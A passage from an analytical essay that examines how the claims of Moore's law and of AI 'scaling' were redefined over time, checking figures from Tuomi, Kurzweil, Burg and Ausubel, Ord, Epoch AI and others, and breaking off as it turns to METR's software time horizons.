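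By 2002 Intel's website was attributing the 18-month doubling period to Moore's 1965 article. The semiconductor industry's official roadmap defined the law as doubling every 18 months, but its near-term forecasts for processors assumed a doubling every three years. *Physics Today* printed a graph in which transistor counts doubled every 26 months, but the caption implied 18 months.

Intel's transistor counts fit a doubling every two years better than a doubling every 18 months. Its first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion by then. Doubling every two years would have produced 52 million, which is 24% too high. The two-year line fits worse in 1997, when it gives 18 million and the Pentium II had 7.5 million. Later counts came closer to the line partly because they included the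 fast memory that processors had begun to carry, which packs transistors more tightly than the rest of the chip. In 1998 Intel raised the count of its Celeron from 7.5 million to 19 million within months, mostly by adding memory to the chip.

Tuomi concludes that Moore's law "never was valid". His figures refute the 18-month version but fit the two-year version better. The average doubling time from 1971 to 2000 was 24.5 months, although growth was uneven. A forecaster who allowed for an error of a factor of two in either direction would have been wrong in 1997 and right in 2000.

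The 18-month figure looks like a mistake that people copied. Nobody seems to have proposed it as a revision, with a reason and a date, so there is little to judge it by.

### Speed, until chips ran too hot

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and the extra speed did not make chips run hotter. The power a chip uses in switching is roughly

P = N × C × V² × f,

where N is the number of transistors, C is the capacitance of each (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every length by a factor k and lower the voltage by k too. C falls by k and V² by k². If they then raise f by k, each transistor uses 1/k² as much power as before. Since k² times as many now fit into the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out these rules in 1974.

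By the mid-2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors had begun to leak current even when switched off. With V fixed, the same step leaves each transistor's power unchanged and multiplies the heat per square millimetre by k². In a typical generation k is about 1.4, so the heat per square millimetre would double each time. To avoid this, engineers stopped raising the clock speed with each generation. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004 and at 6.2 billion in 2024. If the speed had doubled every 18 months, it would have reached nearly 40 trillion.

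Whether the speed version held before then depends on how one measures speed. Tuomi used Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second, or MIPS, which doubled about every three years between 1971 and 1995. In their standard textbook, John Hennessy and David Patterson used suites of test programs and found gains of 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, a doubling every 20 months. MIPS is a poor measure because one instruction can do far more work than another, but Tuomi notes that manufacturers learned to tune their software to the test programs. The trend has since failed on either measure. Hennessy and Patterson put recent gains at about 3% a year, a rate at which speed would take some 20 years to double.

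Chip makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. *Accelerated architectures create programming opportunities* (2018) judges this change sound in principle but unsuccessful as first carried out. Many programs are hard to speed up this way because some of their steps must happen in order. If those steps make up 5% of a program's work, 64 cores make it about 15 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster. Someone who defends the trend by adding up the speed of all the cores has therefore changed what is being measured, and should admit to users of ordinary programs that the old claim failed.

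Conte, Track and DeBenedictis (2015) admitted in *Rebooting Computing* that the yearly exponential gains in performance had ended. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Conte (2017) added that Moore had never promised faster computers, only cheaper transistors. That is right about what Moore wrote in 1965, and narrowing the claim this way is fair as long as the people who were promised speed are told that the promise failed. Oddly, Conte then said that the number of transistors the same price could buy doubled every 18 months.

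### Density and its six waves

A chip can hold more transistors if the transistors are smaller or the chip is larger. Moore included growth in chip size, but the popular version of his law, which counts transistors per square inch, leaves it out. Burg and Ausubel (2021) separated the two effects in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, using Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. Transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, while chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. The later figures are consistent, because a 33-month doubling in density and an 8.3-year doubling in area together double transistors per chip about every 25 months.

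They then asked whether density had grown exponentially at all. They fitted a series of S-shaped curves to the densest chip of each year. In each curve, growth speeds up, slows and levels off before the next curve takes over. The best fit had six curves.

| Wave | Midpoint | Years to go from 10% to 90% of its rise | Final density compared with the previous wave's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | 6.1 | First wave |
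| B | 1972 | 5.5 | 19 times |
| C | 1980 | 7.5 | 8 times |
| D | 1991 | 5.3 | 11 times |
| E | 1999 | 4.9 | 22 times |
| F | 2008 | 9.5 | 13 times |

The growth factors follow from the ceilings Burg and Ausubel fitted. For wave F they print a ceiling of 10^9.95 transistors per square millimetre, far outside their confidence interval of 10^6.9 to 10^7.0 and almost certainly a misprint for 10^6.95. They describe each wave as at least a tenfold rise in about six years, followed by at least three years with hardly any growth, though wave C falls a little short of tenfold.

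The six waves scored −46, two longer waves −40 and the exponential, with one change of rate, −26. Lower is better on this score, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. But the six waves need 18 fitted parameters for at most 55 yearly points, and Burg and Ausubel did not hold back any years to test the waves' predictions. A record of the best chip so far also tends to move in steps, because it stays flat until somebody ships a better one. The fit is good evidence that progress was uneven, but weaker evidence that there were exactly six waves or that a seventh is coming.

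Four flat years would be a clear miss for a steady exponential, but under the wave model they may be the ordinary gap before the next rise, so a proponent can wait. Burg and Ausubel thought in 2021 that a new wave was due and speculated that density would level off after one or two more. To make that a fair test, they would have had to say how long a gap can last before it counts as the end of growth.

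Their own data could not settle the question, because Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014. Nvidia still publishes some of these figures for its graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and now run most AI systems. Its P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, and its H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814. Density rose about fourfold in six years, doubling about every 36 months. That is close to Intel's old pace, though for a different company and a different kind of chip.

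By then other engineers had declared the law over. Patterson told a conference in 2018 that the industry was a factor of 15 behind it, according to Slashdot's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018). At a two-year doubling time, that is a delay of nearly eight years. He then discussed the end of performance doubling every 18 months, a separate claim that had failed more than ten years earlier.

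### Packages and graphics processors

Counting transistors per package instead of per chip makes the trend look much faster. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, joins two large chips in one package and has 208 billion transistors. From the P100 to the B200, the number of transistors per package doubled about every 25 months, almost exactly the rate Moore projected in 1975.

Counting this way is reasonable because a buyer uses the whole package and the two chips work as one processor. Moore suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts in separate packages. But two chips need roughly twice the silicon of one, so the count can rise without any transistor becoming smaller or cheaper. Burg and Ausubel mention an extreme case, a processor from the start-up Cerebras that is 56 times the size of the largest graphics processor and has 1.2 trillion transistors.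 If the count ignores chip size, that one product put the industry years ahead of schedule. Anyone who counts transistors per package should at least report the cost per transistor too, since falling cost was the reason for Moore's original forecast.

Another replacement measure is the speed of graphics processors. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2023 that a single processor had become about a thousand times faster at running AI models in ten years, which is a doubling every year. He also broke the gain down by source, much as Moore had done in 1975. Storing numbers in fewer bits contributed a factor of 16, instructions that each do more work 12.5, skipping multiplications by zero 2, and better manufacturing only 2.5.

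That breakdown makes the claim easy to test but harder to extend. Designers have gone from 32 bits to 8 and are now moving to 4, so they have few halvings left. The next thousandfold gain would need other sources, just as growth after 1975 had to continue without further gains from clever packing. Calling this trend Moore's law obscures where the gains came from, because shrinking components contributed the second-smallest share.

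### A law that cannot end

In 1995 Moore said that "Moore's law" had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that looks like a straight line on semi-log paper, and joked that he hesitated to review its origins in case he restricted its definition. On semi-log paper, equal distances up the page stand for equal multiples, so anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year makes a straight line. Moore later wrote, in a chapter of *Understanding Moore's Law*, that people had stretched the term to nearly any exponential change in technology.

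In *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017), the engineer Erik DeBenedictis described the law as a fluid idea that cannot end because its definition changes with the industry. He had co-written the 2015 announcement that one form of the law, yearly gains in performance, was finished.

This is an accurate description of how the industry uses the phrase. The law has long been a target as well as a forecast. According to the Computer History Museum, after the physicist and engineer Carver Mead named the law, managers around the world were expected to deliver the breakthroughs it required. Mollick (2006) describes a loop in which predictions become production goals, and meeting those goals makes the law look sounder. An industry can sensibly revise a target whenever it likes, as a company revises a budget.

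A forecast, unlike a target, has to be able to fail, so a general claim that Moore's law still holds should not reassure anyone. An investor who wants to know what a transistor will cost in five years needs a specific version of the law and that version's track record.

### Tuomi and Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil extended the claim beyond integrated circuits. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he calls Moore's law just one method of bringing exponential growth to computers. His chart shows calculations per second for $1,000 since about 1900, across five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He claimed that this quantity had kept rising as each kind of hardware replaced the last, and that its doubling time had fallen from about three years at the start of the twentieth century to two years in the middle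 and one year by the end. He expected a sixth kind of hardware to take over when integrated circuits reached their limits.

Tuomi had attacked all such claims in 2002. In August 2003, Emerson (2003) announced in *Technological Acceleration* that the two men would debate at a conference at Stanford, together with the biologist Michael Denton.

Tuomi's first argument was that nobody has defined computing power well enough to say that it grows exponentially. A computer's speed depends on its memory, its software and the job it is doing. For his second argument, he used economists' price indexes, which adjust for improvements in a computer's quality, to test whether the cost of computing had halved every 18 months. In the index he relied on most, prices for desktop computers fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He converted these to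 halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months and concluded that the claim was false.

The conversion is wrong. A price that falls 41% a year is multiplied by 0.59 each year, and

0.59^t = 0.5

gives t = 1.3 years, or 16 months. Tuomi's 24 months is what one gets by dividing the price by 1.41 each year. Correcting all three figures gives about 42, 20 and 16 months. On this index, then, desktop computers beat the 18-month version in the late 1990s, and the fall in prices had been speeding up, which is what Kurzweil said was happening.

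Tuomi still had a good argument, because the indexes gave different results. A different method put the fall in prices at only 17% a year for 1995 to 2000, which is a halving every 45 months, and some methods showed prices rising. The two sides had not chosen an index, and whether an 18-month claim passes or fails depends on which one they use.

Kurzweil replied in writing in 2003. His best-known argument was that if Tuomi were right, two computers Kurzweil himself had used could not have existed. One, at MIT in 1967, ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran at 1,000 MIPS. If "several million" means five million, MIPS per dollar had risen ten-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 18 or 19 months.

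This is strong evidence of enormous growth, which Tuomi had never denied. It is much weaker evidence that the growth was exponential, since two points give an average rate but don't show the path between them. It also compares a mainframe built for a university with a mass-market personal computer, using the unit that Tuomi had dismissed as irrelevant. The price indexes compare similar machines from one year to the next, so they leave out some of the gain people made by moving to a new kind of computer. Kurzweil wanted to count that gain, which was reasonable for his purpose, but he had no rule for choosing the machine to represent each year.

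Both men also made predictions that are hard to test. Tuomi wrote that the conditions behind the industry's rapid growth were about to end, but did not say when or how much growth would slow. Kurzweil expected new hardware to take over, but did not say what would count as failure. The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil gave no reason why the new technologies should improve at the old rate. Kling argued that extending a trend is least safe when its cause is about to change.

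According to the introduction to *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (Kurzweil, 2003), Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicts that computers will have outpaced the human brain in computing power by 2020. He estimated the brain's speed at 20 million billion calculations a second. The largest supercomputers reached that speed around 2012, so the forecast came true early if any computer counts, but Kurzweil's forecast was for a machine costing about $1,000.

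By that standard, Kurzweil's forecast missed by a wide margin. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics processor, which went on sale in September 2020 for $699, could do about 30 trillion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers. That is 43 trillion per $1,000, not counting the price of the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's figure was about 470 times higher. On 8-bit numbers the same processor could do 238 trillion, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 60. Kurzweil's chart doesn't list the number of bits. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he extended the chart to Google's AI chips, whose advertised speeds are for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so part of the recent rise comes from switching to lower-precision calculations.

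The rate of improvement has also fallen short of Kurzweil's prediction. He said the doubling time would keep shrinking from one year, but it has more than doubled. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Supercomputer growth has slowed too. Data Center Knowledge reports that performance grew a thousandfold between 2002 and 2013, doubling about every 13 months, and then grew only about 40% a year, doubling every two years. The supercomputer figures leave out what the machines cost, so they are weaker evidence about Kurzweil's measure.

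Kurzweil partly meets the conditions for a legitimate scope change. He chose calculations per dollar before clock speeds stopped rising, and he openly said that Moore's law would run out, so he did not invent the measure to rescue a failed forecast. A proponent who uses his chart today has less excuse, because its forecast for 2020 has since missed. At a doubling every two and a half years, the 470-fold shortfall would take about 22 years to make up, which puts the $1,000 brain in the early 2040s.

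## From larger training runs to longer reasoning: what "scaling" has meant in AI

Moore's law acquired its many versions over decades, but the word "scaling" went through a similar change in about four years. In 2020, AI researchers used it to mean training larger models on more text. By the end of 2024, company executives also used it to mean letting a trained model work longer on each question. Whether that change was fair depends on what people had originally claimed, and they had used "scaling" for two different claims.

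### Error and ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is just the scaling law for a model's error. The strong hypothesis adds that new abilities appear as the error falls. An argument about compression connects the two. A model cannot memorise text it has never seen, so to predict such text well it has to find the regularities behind it. Finding enough of them is supposed to amount to modelling the world the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting the next word well enough means understanding the reality that produced it.

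Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak hypothesis uninteresting, though a flattening curve would refute it. People care about the loss because they expect lower loss to bring new abilities, and if it brought none, it would hardly matter whether the curve held. The strong hypothesis matters a great deal, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think nobody can refute it. Its supporters say abilities go from almost absent to almost perfect over a small range of model sizes, and that nobody can predict which ability will appear or when. A model with no new abilities therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, because they may still appear in the next one.

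Calling the law "uninteresting" goes too far. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say themselves, engineers use it to choose a design from small, cheap runs, and a company that chose wrongly would waste a very expensive run. Their statement of the law also needs to be more precise. They put the exponent between 0.07 and 0.35 in one passage and between 0.1 and 0.35 in another. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.05 for language models, which is outside both ranges, so the study that made scaling laws famous refutes the weak hypothesis as they state it.

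They have a good point, though, that loss can fail to reflect ability. Loss is an average over all the words in a test text. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on doing arithmetic correctly, and a model's loss on those words drops from 5 to 1 as it learns to add. That lowers its average loss by only 0.004. Noise would hide a change that small, but a user would notice at once that the model had learned to add.

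Their conclusion about the strong hypothesis follows largely from how they define it. If an ability counts as emergent only when nobody could have predicted it, then a correct prediction shows only that the ability wasn't emergent, so it can't support the hypothesis.

### Forecasting an ability

Some of the apparent suddenness comes from the way people score tests. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

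P(whole answer correct) = p^10.

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts this from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 lifts it to 90%. On a test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although p has been rising all along. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe how Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in 2023. The GPT models' sudden gains in arithmetic disappeared when the team counted the number of wrong tokens, and the team could produce similar jumps in image models by choosing a harsher measure.

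Rushing and Gomez-Lavin count this as one more criticism of the strong hypothesis. It also gives proponents a reply, because if they find a smooth measure underneath a jumpy one, they can extrapolate the smooth measure and convert the result. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts did well except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than predicted. OpenAI also reported a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

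So people can forecast some abilities, mainly on tasks that smaller models sometimes complete. If small models never succeed at a task, there is no score to extrapolate. OpenAI published its forecast together with the result, so outsiders have to trust that the forecast came first. Still, the example breaks the strong hypothesis into claims that can fail one at a time, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend.

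Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question what test scores show about a language model's abilities. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which psychologists take as evidence of a shared underlying ability. Commentators have credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point to an analysis in which language models' results lack this pattern, and conclude that the number is close to meaningless. So a forecaster could predict a model's exam mark exactly and still not know what else the model can do.

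### The turn to test-time compute

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Two charts in the announcement showed o1's score on a hard mathematics exam rising, one with the computing power spent on this training and the other with test-time compute, the computing power spent on answering.

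Two months later The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Sutskever, who had left to found a rival company, as saying that gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On 19 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a company conference that "we are seeing the emergence of a new scaling law", referring to test-time compute.

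Marcus thought "scaling" had lost its meaning. By his account, it once meant that someone could predict almost exactly how well a model would do from its data and computing power, and companies made very expensive bets on that basis. Now it meant expecting some improvement, of unknown size, from some unspecified change. He added that longer reasoning costs more for every question but helps with only some. By OpenAI's own figures, o1 sometimes did no better than GPT-4. He guessed that the method would work best in closed fields such as mathematics, where a developer can generate plenty of problems with reliable answers.

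Marcus's complaint is a fair criticism of the people selling AI, but it is less fair to the research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just compared the scaling results to finding a new square in the periodic table. But Kaplan and colleagues predicted loss, and left open whether lower loss would make models more useful. Nobody had an exact law for how well a model would do in general, so there was none to water down later. Marcus also remembers the old promise as one of exponential gains, but under the law each further cut in loss requires far more resources than the last.

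The move to test-time compute was well justified under the conditions for a legitimate scope change. In 2021, Andy Jones had used board games to measure how much training a program's thinking time can replace, and OpenAI published the o1 charts before the reports about Orion. But the new claim was much weaker as a prediction. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on their computing-power axes, and Nadella did not say how many marks a tenfold increase in computing power should add, or on which tasks. He also presented the new law as an addition to the old one, without conceding that the old one had failed.

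Marcus's own position had a similar gap. He wrote that the new laws would "eventually run out", which no result can refute, though he has also made bets with dates. He also took disappointing products as evidence that models had fallen short of what the laws predicted. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) pointed to xAI's Grok 3 model, which used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes. With an exponent of 0.05, 15 times the computing power should lower the loss by about 13%, and a list of mistakes can't show whether the loss fell by that much.

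### What "a wall" could mean

People who said in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall could have meant any of four things.

| Claim | What would show it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The loss curve bent | A loss above the fitted curve, at a known amount of computing power | A product that disappoints its users |
| Lower loss stopped bringing ability | Loss falls on schedule, but results on useful tasks do not improve | A smaller gain from a smaller increase in computing power |
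| Data or money ran out | Developers cannot find the text or the funds for the next run | A flatter curve |
| Frontier progress slowed | The best systems improve less each year, whatever method produced them | One method reaching its limit |

Outsiders can't check whether the loss curve bent for the largest models of the leading American companies, because those companies no longer publish the loss. Even a published curve can mislead. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord noted that the Chinchilla curve is not quite straight on logarithmic axes, and took this as a sign that scaling is even worse than a power law. But a power law with a floor, a level that the loss approaches but never goes below, always bends this way on those axes. Suppose that the floor is 1.7 and that ten times the computing power removes 30% of the loss above it. A model with a loss of 3 then improves to about 2.6, a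 drop of 13%, while a model with a loss of 2 improves to about 1.9, a drop of under 5%. The second developer would feel that progress had stalled, even though both models are on the same curve.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it is the best-known example cited to argue that lower loss had stopped improving ability. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that its pre-training used about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4's. Ord's essay puts the increases from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70 times each. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by 19%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. People should therefore have expected a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

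GPT-4.5 was still poor value. OpenAI charged developers far more for it than for its other models and withdrew their access within five months. But OpenAI released it without the reasoning training that o1 had received, so comparing it with reasoning models mixes differences in pre-training with differences in reasoning training. GPT-4.5 is fair evidence that pre-training alone had become an expensive way to improve a product, but weak evidence about loss or how loss relates to ability.

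A shortage of data or money would keep developers from scaling up further, but the scaling law would still hold. One commenter in the online discussion of Ord's October 2025 post *How Well Does RL Scale?* guessed that natural text would run out once training runs reached 10^27 to 10^28 operations, 50 to 500 times what GPT-4 used. Ord's essay cites an estimate that training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer starting from GPT-4 would reach the guessed limit in about three to four and a half years. The same commenter thought money would run short first, since the cost of training had been rising sixfold every two years.

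Progress would continue even then, because better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, according to the same estimate. Together with the fourfold yearly growth in computing power, this makes a twelvefold yearly gain in effective compute. If spending froze, the gain would fall to threefold, and a tenfold increase would take 25 months instead of 11.

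### When one method takes over from another

Proponents of scaling can grant that a particular method has reached its limit but deny that this matters much. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had championed scaling since GPT-3, gave an early version of this argument in 2022. He wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent" and that new benefits kept appearing. He also listed forecasts for the next two years, and later marked several of them right or wrong. He had expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to release powerful models directly, which he now calls his most important error. He had also suggested that automated theorem proving was "perhaps" close to a sudden advance. In July 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

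That is some evidence against the view that nobody can name abilities in advance, but it is weaker than a firm forecast would be, because theorem proving was one hedged suggestion among about twenty predictions. Gwern also allowed that he could be wrong, writing that scaling might finally disappoint in the next two years.

The blogger Scott Alexander took the argument further in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He was answering people who say that language models can never match human intelligence and that the danger is therefore remote. New methods, he wrote, have let scaling continue after an older method stopped turning computing power efficiently into results. As long as the current method works, companies have no reason to risk much on a replacement. If it stops, they will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have, and one of them will carry on from there. The new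 method need not repeat the years of slow growth that the old one went through, because the data centres already exist. He expects progress to resume where language models stop, "going at the same rate". (He also estimates the wait for a new method from the time since the last one, using a rule called Lindy's law.)

This argument extends Kurzweil's from computer hardware to AI, and Kling's objection to the assumed rate applies again. Alexander's list of landmarks, from neural networks in the 1950s to test-time compute in 2024, also includes only ideas that worked, and the early ones are decades apart. But he commits himself to more than Kurzweil did, because "a few months" is a short delay and anyone who picks a measure beforehand can check both the delay and the rate.

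Some of the candidates to replace language models do not look ready to take over without a setback. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) surveys companies working on alternatives. Several are building world models, systems that learn how their surroundings respond to actions. The chief executive of one such company compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, which came out in 2019. World models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, so some companies pay people to do their laundry with a camera strapped to their forehead. Such video is much scarcer than text, and existing data centres cannot make up for the shortage. If language models stalled now and world models replaced them, progress would probably resume from a lower level than language models had reached.

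The change from pre-training to reasoning is Alexander's best example of a quick switch between methods, but it was easier than replacing language models, which is the case his argument requires. Developers kept their pre-trained models and built on them, and reasoning was already working when the reports about pre-training came out.

### What the o1 charts imply about cost

A new method can keep scores rising while making each gain more expensive. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared OpenAI's two charts and found that the two kinds of scaling were far from equal. Both plot marks on AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, against computing power on a logarithmic axis that covers a factor of about 100. Both are roughly straight lines, so

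score = constant + s × log₁₀(C),

where s is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase in computing power, C. With 100 times the test-time compute, the score went from about 20% to 80%, so s is 30. With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it went from about 33% to 66%, so s is about half as large. Twice as many tenfold increases are then needed for the same gain, and going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

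The 10,000 is a round number, and other estimates are also far above 100. A slope of 16.5 points gives about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart, on which o1 and its successor o3 rise from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, gives about 7,400.

If the slope for reinforcement learning is half the slope for test-time compute, ten times as much reinforcement learning should improve scores about as much as √10, or roughly three, times as much test-time compute. Ord checked this against charts that compare models at different lengths of reasoning. o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's scores using a third as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord inferred GPT-5's extra training from the pattern he was testing.

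He then converted reinforcement learning compute into its pre-training equivalent. Two earlier estimates had equated 100 times the training compute with 1,000 times the test-time compute. Squaring the 1,000 gives a million, so he estimated that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the reinforcement learning. This result is sensitive to any error in the first conversion, because the second conversion squares it. If 100 times the training compute were worth only 100 times the test-time compute, the answer would be 10,000.

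The early gains were cheap because developers started from almost nothing. Let r be the cost of reinforcement learning as a share of the cost of pre-training. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

The total rises by 9% when r is 0.01 and 5.5-fold when r is 1. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached r = 1 by July 2025, and Ord thought that other companies were not far behind. Test-time compute has no similar early phase in which scaling it up adds little to the total cost. A company pays for it again with every question from every user, so it can't spread the cost over more customers as it does with training.

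### Objections to Ord's reading

One commenter on Ord's October post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, pointed out that the benefits of longer reasoning plateau, and that reinforcement learning raises the plateau. GPT-5 with a huge amount of thinking time does far better than GPT-4 with the same amount. Ord agreed that training makes long reasoning productive, and said this was his point, since a user still has to pay for the reasoning. Both can be right, but the objection means that Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking time holds only in the middle of the curves, where more of either raises the score, and not near the top, where more thinking time can't replace better training.

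Ord had suggested that reinforcement learning scales badly because it gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as predicting text does. Another commenter pointed out that a constant disadvantage shifts a line sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Ord agreed and proposed a better explanation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the length of the model's answers grew steadily with the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, the total compute for n steps grows as n². A hundred times as much compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope.

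If that is the cause, developers can do something about it, for example by controlling the length of answers. The same commenter expected better training problems to help too, and guessed that a GPT-sized step would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the reinforcement learning, instead of Ord's figure of a million times. The gap between the two figures shows how little anyone outside the companies knows.

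Others doubted that an exam score is the right thing to measure. Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills that ordinary text does not contain, and those may be worth more than a few extra points on an exam. Some also questioned whether users would refuse to pay, since a model that can finish longer tasks does more valuable work. Ord replied that someone who pays about a dollar a day now won't pay a thousand, though he accepted that companies might pay much more for work such as programming.

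He also softened his conclusion. In October he wrote that developers might get one more jump from ten times the reinforcement learning. By November he had changed this to "another jump or two" from ten or a hundred times as much. Both versions concern the cost of one method, so overall progress could continue if algorithms or chips improved quickly enough.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on pre-training since GPT-4.5 comes mostly from people with a commercial interest in it. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, said in November 2025 that better pre-training had helped Gemini 3 improve on its predecessor by as much as his team had ever seen. He published no losses, so his statement can't show that the scaling curve held, but it counts against the idea that pre-training could no longer improve models.

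In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues tested whether the results of reinforcement learning can be predicted as compute grows. They fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training runs and used them to predict the rest, including one run of 100,000 processor-hours, and the predictions held up. They also found that training recipes differ in both the performance ceiling they reach and how quickly they approach it. This partly answers Marcus, because it makes scaling predictable again for a given recipe and set of problems. However, the slope Ord read off the o1 charts may not carry over to other recipes, and a developer who sticks with one recipe should expect performance gains to level off.

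Checking whether frontier progress slowed requires a measure that covers both old and new models. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can keep comparing models after the older tests become too easy for them. Epoch AI gives the following scores for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Released | Index | Points per year since the model above |
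|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The yearly rates depend on which models one picks, and Epoch AI's editions differ by a few tenths of a point. Its own estimates use every model that set a record. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. An update with data to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

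By this index, anyone who took the reports of late 2024 to mean that frontier progress was about to slow has so far been wrong. The record also fits Alexander's expectation that progress would continue at the old rate or better when the main method changed. The index doesn't test the other three claims about a wall. It doesn't include losses, so it can't show whether the loss curve has bent. Scores can rise because of pre-training, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so a rise doesn't show whether lower loss still leads to greater ability. The index also records the best result without subtracting its cost, so rising scores are compatible with Ord's view that each gain is getting more expensive.

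Sutskever's best-known remark on the subject is also compatible with a rising index. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, a podcaster, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now back in an "age of research", only with big computers. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do, though many people heard his remark as another claim that AI had hit a wall. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified that current methods would keep improving, though "something important" would still be missing.

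Sutskever thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn as efficiently as people do. His company, which had raised $3 billion, exists to look for that ability, so he had an interest in saying that research matters more than size, though he could still be right. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is among the companies scaling hardest, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still needed at about 50%. But Sutskever did not say which test a model lacking this ability would fail, or how large an improvement would count as a transformation. Without those details, a rise of 17 points in 13 months can't count as evidence for or against his view.

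## Whether a trend in software tasks carries over to other work

The Epoch Capabilities Index can't show which kinds of work AI systems are getting better at. METR's time horizon has the opposite limitation, because it covers mostly software tasks. People still often cite it when they discuss the future of office work, or of all work. Whether that is reasonable depends on which of three claims they are making.

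### Level, rate and lag

The simplest claim, about level, is that AI systems have the same time horizon in another domain as in software. A claim about rate is only that the two horizons double equally fast, however far apart they are. A claim about lag is that the other domain's horizon will grow as software's did, but some years later.

Suppose the horizons in software and computer use (clicking through programs and websites) both double every seven months, while the horizon in contract law doubles every 14 months.

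| Month | Software | Computer use | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h 40 min | 1 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 14 | 6 h 40 min | 4 min | 3 h 20 min |
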